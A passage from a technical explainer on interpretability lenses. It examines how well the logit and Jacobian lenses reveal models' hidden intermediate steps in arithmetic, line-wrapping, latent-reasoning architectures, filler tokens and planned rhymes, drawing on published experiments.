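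The shape affects which numbers a lens is likely to confuse. If the four circles were the same size and perpendicular to one another, the similarity of two numbers that differ by $d$, leaving out the line, would be

$$\sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi d}{T}$$

For 40 compared with itself, this is 4. For 40 and 50 it is 3.81, because they occupy the same place on three of the circles. For 40 and 41 it is only 1.12. In GPT-J, the circles with longer periods are larger, which makes close neighbours more alike than in this example. A lens that reads such a state would tend to return several related numbers, and the correct one may not rank first.

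To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem such as 12 + 5. They then replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's approximation of the original state and measured how much the logit of the original answer rose. In GPT-J, the approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual hidden state. An approximation of the same size from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect.

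The helix does not fully describe how these models store numbers. On integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the principal components did better than the helix.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds two numbers using what they call the Clock algorithm. Each number is first represented as a helix at its own token. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token, where the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, then convert this helix into logits.

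Before the MLPs combine the two numbers, no lens with a fixed matrix can read the exact sum from their helices. For example, a linear score that detects even sums would have to be positive when both numbers are even or both are odd, and negative in the two mixed cases. This is impossible because any linear score is a part that depends on the first number plus a part that depends on the second, so the scores for the two even-sum cases add up to the same total as the scores for the two mixed cases. The rough size of the sum is easier to read, since adding the two positions on the line is a linear operation.

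Once the MLPs have formed the sum, a suitable linear map can extract the answer from the hidden state. The logit lens may still not show it until the last third of the network has converted the helix into the directions of the number tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results suggest this delay, although they come from patching, not lens readouts.

Anthropic's researchers found repeating patterns of numbers when they applied the Jacobian lens to a model's weights. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a feature that becomes active when the sum of two numbers ends in 95. The feature comes from a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP using features that are rarely active. The direction the feature reads from the hidden state scores highly for numbers that end in 5 and for numbers whose last two digits are close to 95, and the two conditions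 together pick out 95. The patterns repeat every 10 and every 100 numbers. These are also two of the periods in GPT-J's helix, but the match doesn't show that the model Anthropic studied stores numbers on circles.

### The steps of a three-part sum

The same work used the Jacobian lens to follow a longer calculation in Claude Opus 4.5. Given the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the model correctly answered 49. To reach that answer, it has to compute 21 and then 42, neither of which appears in the prompt or the answer.

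The researchers tracked the ranks of 21, 42 and 49 at the last token. All three were missing from the readout in roughly the first third of the network, then rose together. They separated at about 71% of the network's depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. The joint rise shows that a good rank is weak evidence on its own. The rank of 49 was already improving before 42 reached the top, perhaps because the model was preparing for a number of about that size.

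To test whether the order reflects the calculation, the researchers changed each value by patching, without using the lens's directions. They averaged the hidden states over many prompts in which the first step gives another number, such as 30, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it gives 21. They added the difference to the hidden state at a single layer. If the model uses this state for the next step, its answer should move towards 30 × 2 + 7 = 67.

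Changing 21 in this way flipped the answer at around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. Changing 42 had an effect at around layer 79, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. Each value therefore mattered at about the depth where it reached the top of the readout. These depths are approximate because the researchers measured only 25 evenly spaced layers, so 71 and 79 are just two measurement steps apart. Patching at these depths also doesn't show that the model uses the directions that the lens assigns to "21" and "42".

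Swapping those directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested them more directly. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70 (63 + 7), and replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). In both cases, the model carried out the remaining steps on the new value. If the direction for 63 had simply pushed the model towards a particular output, both swaps should have produced the same answer.

The readout was much less informative about the numbers in the prompt. To trace the calculation, the researchers split each hidden state into a few Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder, and measured how strongly each part influenced later ones. The readout contained "doubled" but never the number 2 by name, and swapping "doubled" for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. The model had apparently merged the multiplication sign and the 2 into one operation.

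For the first addition, only the result, 21, was visible. It showed some influence from "seventeen" and none from the 4, and swapping either number in the prompt had almost no effect on the answer. Swapping the 7 made the expected new answer more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer. Most of the influence on the output passed through the remainder, so the named steps only partly account for the calculation.

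These traces would probably look worse with the logit lens, which scored substantially lower than the Jacobian lens on prompts about the order of operations. But the logit lens can still find some intermediate numbers. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, both lenses returned "nine" and then "seven". The Jacobian lens also returned "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers. In the three-part sum, 21 first reached the top rank at about layer 71. By that depth in Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens has begun to return useful intermediate concepts, though its top word still often differs from the Jacobian lens's. If the same holds for Opus 4.5, the logit lens may show part of that sequence too.

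### Swapping number words

The swaps of 21 and 42 worked on numbers that the model had computed itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a larger test that swapped words already in the prompt, where the method failed completely for numbers. The test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four possible words and four kinds of question in each category. For countries, the questions included the capital, the language and the continent. The test swapped France for China, for example, and checked whether all the answers became the ones for China.

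Each category had 48 swaps, with 12 ordered pairs of words for each kind of question. The expected new answer was the model's top prediction in 42 of the 48 swaps for countries and in none for number words. For months and animals combined, it was the top prediction in 34 of 96 swaps, more often for months than for animals.

When a swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer, although the expected new answer often moved up the ranking. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes across all categories from 76 to 101 out of 192. The researchers conclude that many failed swaps moved the hidden state in the right direction, but not far enough.

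A swap only exchanges the amounts of two concepts, so it hardly changes a state that contains little of either. For example, if a state contains 0.2 units of "three" and none of "five", each amount changes by only 0.2 units, or 0.4 at double strength. The researchers measured how strongly the original word was present by taking the cosine similarity between the hidden state before the swap and the word's lens direction. This similarity was highest for countries and lowest for number words, and it predicted well which swaps would succeed.

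The failure with numbers has two possible explanations. One is that the model calculates with small integers in a part of the hidden state that the Jacobian lens isn't meant to cover. The lens detects concepts that the model is ready to put into words, and a practised calculation may not need numbers in that form. The other is that the number is ready to be put into words, but its representation doesn't line up with the lens's direction for the number token.

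The second explanation could be true if the model represents numbers as a helix. It might store "three" as a position on a line and several circles, while the lens's direction for the token "three" captures only a small part of that pattern. This is a guess, since the experiments didn't look for a helix in Claude. Replacing the hidden state with an average from prompts that contain another number wouldn't decide between the two explanations, because it should change the answer in both cases. A better test would be to find a direction that makes the model say "three" on request, and check whether a swap along it also changes the result of a calculation.

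Both explanations can lead someone reading a lens's output to conclude wrongly that the model isn't using a number. The number can be missing from the readout, or its direction can have no effect, while the model still uses the number correctly. The logit lens has the same risk and is less likely than the Jacobian lens to find a number stored in other coordinates.

### Wrapping lines without a visible count

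To determine whether the next word fits in text with a fixed line width, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains and how many it can hold. The model doesn't write either number, and the only visible result is a line break.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates its distance from the end of a line of text. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens and stores the running total as a position on a curve in a few dimensions. Groups of features each respond to a limited stretch of the curve, and the researchers compare them to place cells, the neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Attention heads then "twist" the curve to estimate the remaining distance.

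Attention scores are dot products, so a rotation of this kind can measure a distance. If the count and the line width are both positions on circles of the same kind, rotating one circle by the angle for five characters aligns the two positions exactly when five characters are left, and a head that does this would respond most strongly at that point. Finally, the model arranges its estimates along perpendicular directions, so a linear rule can determine whether to break the line. The researchers supported this account with causal interventions and found character sequences that disrupt the counting, much as visual illusions disrupt sight.

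None of these steps requires the word "forty". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used the Jacobian lens and eleven short passages to test whether the word would appear anyway. The model either continued the passage at the same line width, reported the number of characters in a line, or gave the first letter of that number. It was correct on nearly every trial of each task.

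In one passage, the model continued the text and wrapped it at about the right column, but no number appeared among the top three tokens at any position in the prompt. When asked for the count instead, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although it never had to write one. Across the eleven passages, numbers were almost entirely absent when the model only continued the text.

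The researchers then swapped each number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties. The reported count changed from 46 to 65, and the first letter from "F" to "S", but the model still broke the line in the same place. The unchanged line break is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the hidden states contain almost nothing along the number tokens' directions, the swap barely changes them. The result confirms that the line break doesn't depend on those directions, but it can't show where the count is. The experiments on a different model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggest where it is.

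The line-wrapping task breaks two of the logit lens's assumptions. The count lies on a curve that need not match the directions of the number tokens, and the model uses the count to determine whether to break the line rather than outputting it as the next token. In the letter-counting prompts in the section on erasure, by contrast, the model had to output the count itself. The logit lens would probably show the line break once the model had computed that prediction, but the absence of numbers before then would not indicate whether the model was counting.

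Asking a model to count can make a number appear in the readout, though not reliably the right one. In one trial, Sonnet 4.5 was told to count the characters in each line silently. After a line of 40 characters, the Jacobian lens returned "forty" together with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". A helix would produce this mix of close neighbours and numbers ten apart, though "thirty" and "fifty" may have appeared only because they are round numbers. Over many such trials with Opus 4.5, 14% to 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true line width, depending on the wording of the instruction.

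## Models that reason in hidden states instead of words

The models in the earlier sections had to finish their unwritten steps in a single pass through the layers. Some newer designs let a model compute for longer without producing text. The logit lens is an obvious way to check whether such a model solves a problem step by step, since the steps never reach the output. But these designs also weaken the link between hidden states and words that the lens relies on.

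### Two ways to compute without writing

An ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token, then uses that token's embedding as the next input. In one newer design, the model skips the token and uses the hidden state itself as the next input, sometimes after a learned transformation. It produces several of these vectors, called continuous thoughts, before it writes an answer.

The logit lens is exact at the last layer of an ordinary model, because its readout there is the model's output. A continuous thought also comes from the last layer, but it only has to be a useful input for the next step, and the model never has to turn it into a word. Even a last-layer readout may therefore mean nothing.

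The other design is a looped model, which passes the hidden state through the same layers repeatedly. In an ordinary network with 32 layers, a state at layer 30 is close to the output and usually in coordinates similar to the output's. In a looped model that runs four layers 16 times, the fourth layer sends its result back to the first layer 15 times and on to the output only once. A state can therefore be late in the computation and still be in a form meant for the first layer.

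### Continuous thoughts on a task with known steps

CODI (Shen et al., 2025) trains one network in two roles. As a teacher, the network writes out every step of a solution. As a student, it produces a fixed number of continuous thoughts and then writes only the answer. Training makes the student's hidden states just before the answer more similar to the teacher's.

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer model this way, with six thoughts, on an arithmetic task. Each problem is a list of numbers $x_1, x_2, \dots$ The model starts from $s_1 = x_1$ and has to compute

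$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the first step gives 3 × 4 + 1 = 13, the intermediate concept. The second gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, and subtracting 50 leaves the answer, 16.

On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens recovered the intermediate number. The number's average probability was between 0.36 and 0.71 at each of the six thoughts, compared with 0.02 for a random guess among 50 numbers. Linear probes identified the number with almost perfect accuracy.

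To check whether the model uses this number, Liang and Pan inserted hidden states from a second problem that had the same last input but a different intermediate number. Doing this at the first thought changed the model's answer to the second problem's answer in 80% of cases. The rate was 72% at the second thought, 0.5% at the fifth and zero at the sixth, although the lens could decode the number at all six thoughts.

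Another experiment suggests that the model can use the copies of the number in the last thoughts, even though it normally relies on the earlier ones. When the researchers prevented the answer position from attending to any of the thoughts or the markers around them, accuracy fell to 3.8%. It was 47% with only the fifth thought available and 28% with only the sixth. A swap at one position can therefore fail because the model has the same information elsewhere.

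By contrast, the model seems to take the last input directly from the prompt, not through the thoughts. Linear probes didn't find this input in the thoughts. When the researchers corrupted it, restoring the original hidden states at the thoughts didn't repair the answer, but restoring them at the answer position did.

The lens may work so well on this model because of the teacher. In tests on longer problems, removing both the teacher's task and the pull towards the teacher's hidden states made the readable intermediate numbers disappear, but removing only the pull did not. The teacher shares the student's weights and writes intermediate numbers as tokens, so its task probably keeps the student's numbers close to the directions that $W_U$ reads. A continuous-thought model that never learned to write its steps may store them in another form.

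### Steps the model may not need

On three-step problems, the logit lens showed both intermediate numbers in most training runs. On problems with four or more steps, it showed only the last one or two, even when there were 31 steps. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts or up to seven layers didn't make the earlier ones appear.

Representational drift alone can't explain why the logit lens missed the early numbers, because linear probes missed them too. A probe learns its own directions at each layer, and these don't have to match $W_U$. Wrong answers aren't the reason either, because Liang and Pan trained the probes only on problems the model had answered correctly. The model could still store the numbers in a nonlinear form that neither method can detect.

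Liang and Pan propose that the model often doesn't need the early steps. Suppose the last two inputs are 10 and 5, and the state before them is $s$. The answer is then

$$(10s + 1)\cdot 5 + 1 = 50s + 6 \equiv 6 \pmod{50}$$

The answer is 6 whatever $s$ was, so the model can ignore everything before the last two inputs. More generally, an input that shares a factor $d$ with 50 sends $d$ different states to the same next state. This is true of 29 of the 49 possible inputs, so most steps discard some information about the past.

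With a prime modulus such as 41, no input merges two states, so the answer still depends on the whole list and the model would need to carry out the full calculation in its thoughts. But even the last intermediate number disappeared from the readout. On problems of up to 32 numbers, the CODI model's accuracy was about 9% for the moduli 41 and 43 and 8% for 47, compared with 44% for 50 and 91% for 48. A model of the same size that wrote out its steps scored 100% for 41 but only 29% for 43.

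For prime moduli, the numbers are probably missing because the model didn't compute the steps. For a modulus of 50, the model may have found a shortcut that makes the steps unnecessary. A second task, which replaced the arithmetic with random tables of transitions between 50 states, gave the same pattern. On long problems, the last intermediate state was readable when some transitions merged states, but not when none did.

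### A looped model whose readout depends on the layer

In a looped model, the lens's output can change even when the content of the hidden state doesn't. Suppose the two-word model has four looped layers, and each turns the hidden state by 90 degrees without changing the answer it stores. A state that starts as (0, 2), or "Mars", becomes (−2, 0), (0, −2), (2, 0) and then (0, 2) again. The lens decodes these four results as "Mars", "red", "red" and "Mars", and the sequence repeats on every pass.

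Huginn-3.5B shows a similar oscillation. The model has two layers that prepare the input, four that it runs in a loop, and two, called the coda, that produce the output. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, gave it short calculations such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer immediately, and ran the loop 16 times. They read its hidden states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which sends a hidden state through the two coda layers before decoding it. The coda lens resembles the repaired lens for GPT-Neo, which keeps the model's last layer.

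On 100 questions, the rank of the model's eventual answer rose and fell with every pass, and the layers where it ranked well differed between the two lenses. After the fourth looped layer, the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens decoded the same hidden state as "6", "5", "1", "7" and "2". After the first looped layer, the coda lens mostly returned words like "answer" and "clarification", while the logit lens returned several digits.

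Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer may be so different because it has to produce a state that both the first looped layer and the coda can use. The coda lens fits the fourth layer because that layer's output is the coda's normal input. This lens has the same weaknesses as the repaired GPT-Neo lens. The coda was not trained on states from the other layers, and even at the fourth layer, the coda's own computation may produce some of the digits.

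Lu and colleagues then looked for intermediate results, reading each pass only at the layer that suited the lens. They selected 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. Both results rose quickly in the ranking during the first few passes, although one would expect the intermediate result to rise first, such as 6 before 7 for 2 × 3 + 1. The final result usually ranked higher until around the sixth pass, when the order reversed in most examples. The researchers say this reversal could mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer.

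This is weak evidence that Huginn skips the intermediate step. Each pass contains four layers, so Huginn might compute both results in one pass, and a readout taken once per pass would miss their order. The average over 67 questions could also hide an order that appears at different times in different questions. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved the three-part sum, the intermediate and final results also rose together at first, but patching showed that the model used them one after the other.

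No such intervention exists for Huginn. Lu and colleagues say they can't rule out hidden reasoning, and recommend activation patching as a next step. In *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, Wang (2026) likewise treats results from readouts alone as suggestive and gives more weight to interventions.

Huginn's performance suggests that its hidden reasoning is limited. It answered only 19% of the full set of short calculations correctly. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, increasing the number of passes from 4 to 32 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, and further passes didn't help. When it could write out its steps, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the test matched the answer's format.

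### Looped models whose steps the lens recovered

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) combined the lens with interventions on two kinds of small, three-layer looped model. In the main task, the model starts from an entity and follows a list of relations, each leading to another entity. Training rewarded only the final answer and used lists of up to 11 relations.

One of the models adds the input embeddings back at every pass and runs more passes for longer inputs. It gives its answer at a marker token at the end of the input. On chains of 14 relations, the logit lens at this marker returned the correct current entity after every pass, including those beyond the training length. Replacing the marker's hidden state with one from another problem usually made the model apply the original problem's next relation to the other problem's entity, so the lens had found the steps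 that the model was using.

This model never learned to write its steps, so the explanation suggested for CODI doesn't apply. Its intermediate entities can be decoded probably because the number of passes depends on the length of the input. After five passes, the model may be about to answer a short question or be partway through a long one. Training on short questions would then teach it to keep the current entity in a form that $W_U$ can decode.

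The other model receives the input embeddings only once, and training varies its number of passes independently of the length. In this model, the intermediate entities appear at different positions. For example, the fifth entity appears at the fifth relation. On chains of 14 relations, the lens gave the first 11 entities peak probabilities of about 0.95 to 1.00, and the next two 0.90 to 0.92. The probabilities peak at different passes and can fall afterwards, so a readout taken only after the last pass could miss some of the steps.

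Interventions again supported the readout. In 64 problems, the researchers replaced the hidden state at the fifth relation with the state from a chain that had the same relations but a different start. The final answer changed to match the other chain's answer in 73% of cases.

Even when the logit lens reads the correct entity from a hidden state, the model may not be able to use that entity. Liang and colleagues compared a newly computed hidden state with a later version of the same state, which they call "aged". They inserted each version at a later position and checked whether the model applied the next relation to it. The lens still ranked the correct entity first in 97% of the aged states, but the model's score for the next step fell from 0.65 with the new state to 0.04 with the aged one.

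Adding a single direction to the aged state raised the score to 0.70, and subtracting it from a new state lowered the score to 0.03. The same direction worked at positions not used to find it, including some beyond the training length. The hidden state therefore holds both the entity and a signal that determines whether the next step can use the entity, and the lens's top word doesn't reveal this signal.

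The lens's probabilities were more informative on very long chains. On chains of 29 relations, the average peak probability of the correct entity fell from 0.98 at the fifth step to 0.71 at the sixteenth. When the lens assigned an entity a high probability, the prediction at the next step also tended to be stronger. So the falling probability seems to reflect real deterioration in the hidden states, not just a worse fit between the lens and later steps.

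Liang and colleagues also ran the arithmetic task with modulus 50. The models solved problems longer than those in training, but the lens recovered the early intermediate numbers only weakly. With modulus 11, one model succeeded, and its intermediate numbers were much easier to read. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to the same merging of states as in CODI.

Merging also lets the model compute a step only partly. If the current state is 13 and the next input is 10, the model needs only the state's remainder when divided by 5, which is 3. Ten numbers from 0 to 49 have that remainder, and all of them lead to the same next state. A model that stored only the remainder might give 3, 8, 13 and the other seven numbers similar scores, so 13 wouldn't stand out. A lens used to look for 13 would then appear to fail, even though the hidden state holds everything needed for the next step.

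### Several candidates or a poor fit

Continuous thoughts could have an advantage over written ones if a single vector can represent several possible next steps at once. A lens might then return several words with similar probabilities, but it would also return a spread of words if $W_U$ weren't suited to decoding the vector.

In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this with soft tokens, which are weighted mixtures of ordinary token embeddings. Unlike a continuous thought, a soft token has known contents. The researchers chose points where two candidate next words would lead QwQ-32B's reasoning in different directions, and mixed the two with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. They then compared the logit lens's top ten words for the mixture with its top five for each word on its own.

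Over the first two or three layers, words from both continuations became more common in the mixture's readout. After that, the first word's continuation became dominant, and eventually all of its top five words were in the mixture's list. The second continuation faded but didn't disappear, because the two lists share some words. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model briefly keeps both continuations as candidates and then drops one.

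The early layers don't necessarily show parallel reasoning. If $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the embeddings of the two words, the score of a token with unembedding vector $u$ (normalisation aside) is

$$u \cdot (0.6\,e_1 + 0.4\,e_2) = 0.6\,(u \cdot e_1) + 0.4\,(u \cdot e_2)$$

Before the first layer, every score is a weighted average of the scores for the two separate words. Words from both lists can therefore rank highly without any computation, and this can continue as long as the layers treat the mixture roughly linearly.

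The evidence that the second path is later lost is more convincing, because the model's output confirms that the lens hadn't simply lost track of it. For soft tokens that arose during the model's own reasoning, the next-word distribution was usually almost identical to the distribution for the more likely word alone, and often completely different from the one for the second word. However, QwQ-32B had no special training with soft tokens, and a model trained to use mixed inputs might keep both paths for longer.

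The evidence for several candidates is harder to interpret in *Lapras*, a method for language models that answer questions about measurements over time, such as heart signals or temperatures. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Lapras*, adapted CODI's training to these models, again with six continuous thoughts. They decoded the thoughts for one example with the logit lens and measured the spread as

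$$N = 2^{\bar H}$$

where $\bar H$ is the average entropy of the six readouts in bits. If a readout divides its probability evenly among eight words, its entropy is 3 bits and $N$ is 8. The thoughts gave an $N$ of about 22. When the model wrote out its reasoning for the same question, nearly all of the 140 readouts put almost all their probability on one word. Chen and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that each thought keeps several possible continuations open.

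But a readout can have an $N$ of 22 without having 22 plausible candidates. For example, it could put 60% on one word and spread the other 40% evenly over about 420 unrelated words. Such a readout could come from a state with one clear meaning that $W_U$ decodes poorly. A spread-out readout is also less surprising for thoughts than for written reasoning, because training never requires a thought to favour a single next word.

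Some evidence suggests that the lens fits these thoughts. In selected examples, the model's own output step decoded them into readable text containing a description of the signal, inferences from it and the answer. As in CODI, the same network had also learned to write out its reasoning. In another set of examples, one for each task, Chen and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the possible answers as the model reasoned. Two answers often stayed plausible until near the end. This is better evidence for several candidates than the entropy is, because the probability is on valid answers rather than arbitrary words.

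Neither analysis shows that the model uses the alternatives. Chen and colleagues report no test of whether strengthening or weakening a candidate in a thought changes the answer accordingly. They did find that using six thoughts instead of one raised accuracy from 55% to 67% on questions about the consequences of a signal, but changed it by at most about one percentage point on three of the other four tasks. On those three, even a readable series of steps would be weak evidence that the answer depends on every step.

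### Numbers ranked below a filler token

A model can also do hidden computation at positions where it writes meaningless text. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) tested this with a small model that wrote a long row of filler tokens before answering whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The paper froze all of the trained model except its last attention layer, which it retrained to answer with fewer filler tokens. Accuracy improved as the number of available filler tokens increased, which suggests that their hidden states contain information about the answer.

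In *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a similar four-layer model. In the first two layers, the top words at the filler positions were mostly numbers from the input and the intermediate calculations. The filler token began to replace them in layer 3 and dominated layer 4, where a number often ranked second. Bharadwaj concludes that the model computes the steps early and then overwrites them with the filler. Reading only the top word of the last layer would therefore miss the numbers.

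However, half of the training examples contained written-out calculations instead of filler, so the model had learned both formats. Since the last-layer readout is the model's output, a number in second place may only be what the model would write if it switched to the other format. Bharadwaj also recovered whole calculations by choosing the highest-ranked non-filler token whenever the filler ranked first. But each chosen number became part of the text, so the model could do the later steps from the written numbers without any hidden calculation.

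The type of calculation also raises doubt. In the written examples, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, which Bharadwaj notes is incompatible with the parallel way filler tokens work. The model may therefore use a different method to answer when it uses filler. The numbers in the first two layers are better evidence of hidden computation than the second-ranked numbers at the end, but some are just numbers from the input. A clearer test would be to train a model without written-out calculations, then change the numbers found at the filler positions and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

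## Planned rhymes and distant context

A language model is more likely to end the second line of a couplet on a rhyme if it chooses the rhyme word before writing the words that lead up to it. The hidden state at the start of the line may therefore represent a word that the model won't write for another five or six tokens. The logit lens assumes that the hidden state at each position represents information about the next token. In this case that assumption fails, even if every layer uses the same coordinates and no later layer erases anything.

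### How later positions use a hidden state

An attention head at position $s$ reads from every position $t$ up to and including $s$, and adds the following to the residual stream at $s$:

$$\sum_{t \le s} a_{s,t}\,M h_t$$

The weight $a_{s,t}$ is the share of the head's attention that goes to position $t$. The matrix $M$ selects content from the hidden state there and converts it into the form that the head writes. Ignoring normalisation and any layers after the head, position $t$ changes the logit of a token with unembedding vector $u$ at position $s$ by

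$$a_{s,t}\,(u \cdot M h_t) = a_{s,t}\,(M^{\top}u)\cdot h_t$$

The logit lens at position $t$ computes $u \cdot h_t$, which measures the component of $h_t$ along $u$. The later word depends on the component along $M^{\top}u$, and the two directions need not match.

For example, suppose the two-word model has a third dimension that the unembedding matrix ignores, and the hidden state at some position is (2, 0, 3). The lens returns "red" at 88%, and the model does write "red" next. Ten tokens later, a head attends only to this position and copies the third component into the second, which adds (0, 3, 0) to the residual stream at the later position. If nothing else favours either word, the model now writes "Mars" with a probability of 95%. The lens could not show this at the earlier position because its output does not depend on the third component.

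The order of the layers makes this worse. An attention head in layer 30 reads the hidden state that enters layer 30 at the earlier position, and no head reads the final hidden state, which goes only to the output step. Content for later positions therefore has to be present in some earlier layer, but the last layers, where the logit lens works best, can drop it.

### "Coming fight" and "morning light"

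*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a couplet beginning "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the Jacobian lens returned "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." On its own, the readout doesn't show that the model had planned a rhyme, because a marching soldier suggests fighting anyway.

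The researchers then swapped "fight" for "light" in the hidden states, and the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight". A swap that affected only the last word would have produced "coming light", so the word planned for the end of the line also influences the words before it.

The example doesn't show where the model stores the plan. The researchers made the swap at every position, so "light" was also present in the hidden state from which the model predicted "morning" and could have raised that word's probability directly, without attention retrieving anything from the line break. Making the swap only at the line break would test whether attention retrieves the plan from there.

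On the larger set of poetry prompts in the pass@k comparison, the logit lens found the planned rhyme substantially less often than the Jacobian lens, and the tuned lens almost never found it.

Another experiment in the same work gives clearer evidence of retrieval. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its hidden states and asked it to report what it noticed. They also started its reply with a claim that it had detected such a thought, then let the model name the thought. Without any intervention, the most likely answer was "elephant". The Jacobian lens had already shown "elephant" at the comma after "If so" in the user's message.

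To test whether the model took its answer from the hidden states of the user's message, the researchers added the lens's direction for another word, such as "lightning", to those states. The model then reported lightning when it came to name the thought, but didn't write the word earlier in its reply. Across 100 concepts, it named the implanted one in most trials.

In this experiment, a concept implanted in one part of the text had almost no effect on the output until the model had to use it, so someone reading only the predictions in between would have missed it. However, the researchers chose how strongly to implant the concept, and the model retrieved it from the message it was answering, so the experiment doesn't show how well such content persists over long distances.

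### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, ran an early test of how much a single hidden state reveals about tokens after the next one. They used GPT-J-6B, which has 28 layers, and text from the Pile, GPT-J's training dataset. For example, when the model reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and continues with "New York City", they ask whether the hidden state at "in" already reveals "York".

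Two of the methods train a separate linear map for each layer and each distance. One method's maps predict the final hidden state at the later position, which the model's own output step then decodes. This is close to a tuned lens that targets a later position instead of the current one. The other method's maps directly predict the scores of all 50,400 vocabulary tokens.

The other two methods transplant the hidden state from "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt and check whether the model continues with "New York City". The fixed-prompt method uses ordinary text as the prompt, such as a request to say more about something. The learned-prompt method replaces the text with ten vectors trained to make the model produce the original continuation.

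The test set contained 1,000 positions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each method's top token matched GPT-J's own output, using the best layer for each.

| Method | Next token | One further | Two further | Three further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear map to the final hidden state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
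| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

A learned prompt recovered the token after the next one from a single hidden state in almost half of cases, more than twice as often as a baseline that guesses each token from the one before it. The learned prompt worked best on states from the middle layers, which fits the idea that information about later positions needn't last until the end of the network.

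But the two transplant methods use more than the hidden state. To predict the third word of "New York City", they also feed the model "New" and "York", the words that GPT-J had produced. This probably explains why the fixed prompt becomes more accurate with distance, from 20.8% to 36.5%. Given three words of the continuation, the model can often predict the fourth without the transplanted state. A run with the same words but no transplant would show how much the state contributes.

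The linear maps receive only the hidden state, and their accuracy falls with distance. But an accuracy of 29.2% doesn't mean that the model has stored "York" at the word "in". A state that strongly predicts "New" in a sentence about a venue may be enough for a trained map to predict "York", because the two words often occur together. The tuned lens has the same weakness when it returns an answer that the model hasn't computed yet.

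The test also favoured easy cases. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and about 60% of the target tokens were shorter than four characters. A comma or an "of" two words ahead is much easier to guess than a planned rhyme. The results show that one hidden state contains some information about the next few tokens, but they don't measure how often a model plans them.

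### Counting only the same position, or only later ones

The Jacobian lens averages over a hidden state's own position and all later ones, so it could detect a planned word in two ways. It might correct for representational drift, which would help even with a single position, or it might pick up content that matters only at later positions. Gurnee and colleagues compared variants of the lens that separate these effects.

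The same-position variant counts only the effect on the final state at $t' = t$ and blocks attention between positions, which makes it closer to the logit lens. The later-position variant counts only effects on final states at $t' > t$. Another variant holds the attention weights fixed while computing the Jacobian, so changing a hidden state can affect what a head copies but not which positions it attends to.

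In the two-word model, the first two variants can give opposite readouts. If the hidden state is again (2, 0, 3) and a head retrieves the third number in one of every ten texts, the same-position variant scores "red" 2 and "Mars" 0, while the later-position variant scores "red" 0 and "Mars" 0.3 (one tenth of 3). A lens that adds up all positions scores "red" 2 and "Mars" 0.3, so "Mars", the word needed later, ranks second.

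However, Gurnee and colleagues found that the different versions of the lens performed fairly consistently on Sonnet 4.5, both at finding intermediate concepts and in ablations. Holding the attention weights fixed could somewhat increase an ablation's effect.

This suggests that, for the concepts tested, the model uses similar directions for a word it may write now and a word it may write later. It also suggests that the Jacobian lens finds more planned rhymes than the logit lens mainly because it corrects for drift, since even the same-position variant does well. The comparison provides less evidence about content that a model stores along a separate direction until it uses it at a later position, because the prompts were short and the model was already working with their intermediate concepts.

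### Most of the effect comes from a few positions

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, measured how much each pair of positions contributes to the Jacobian lens. They define the energy of a pair as the squared size of its Jacobian:

$$E_l(t,t') = \left\|\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right\|^2$$

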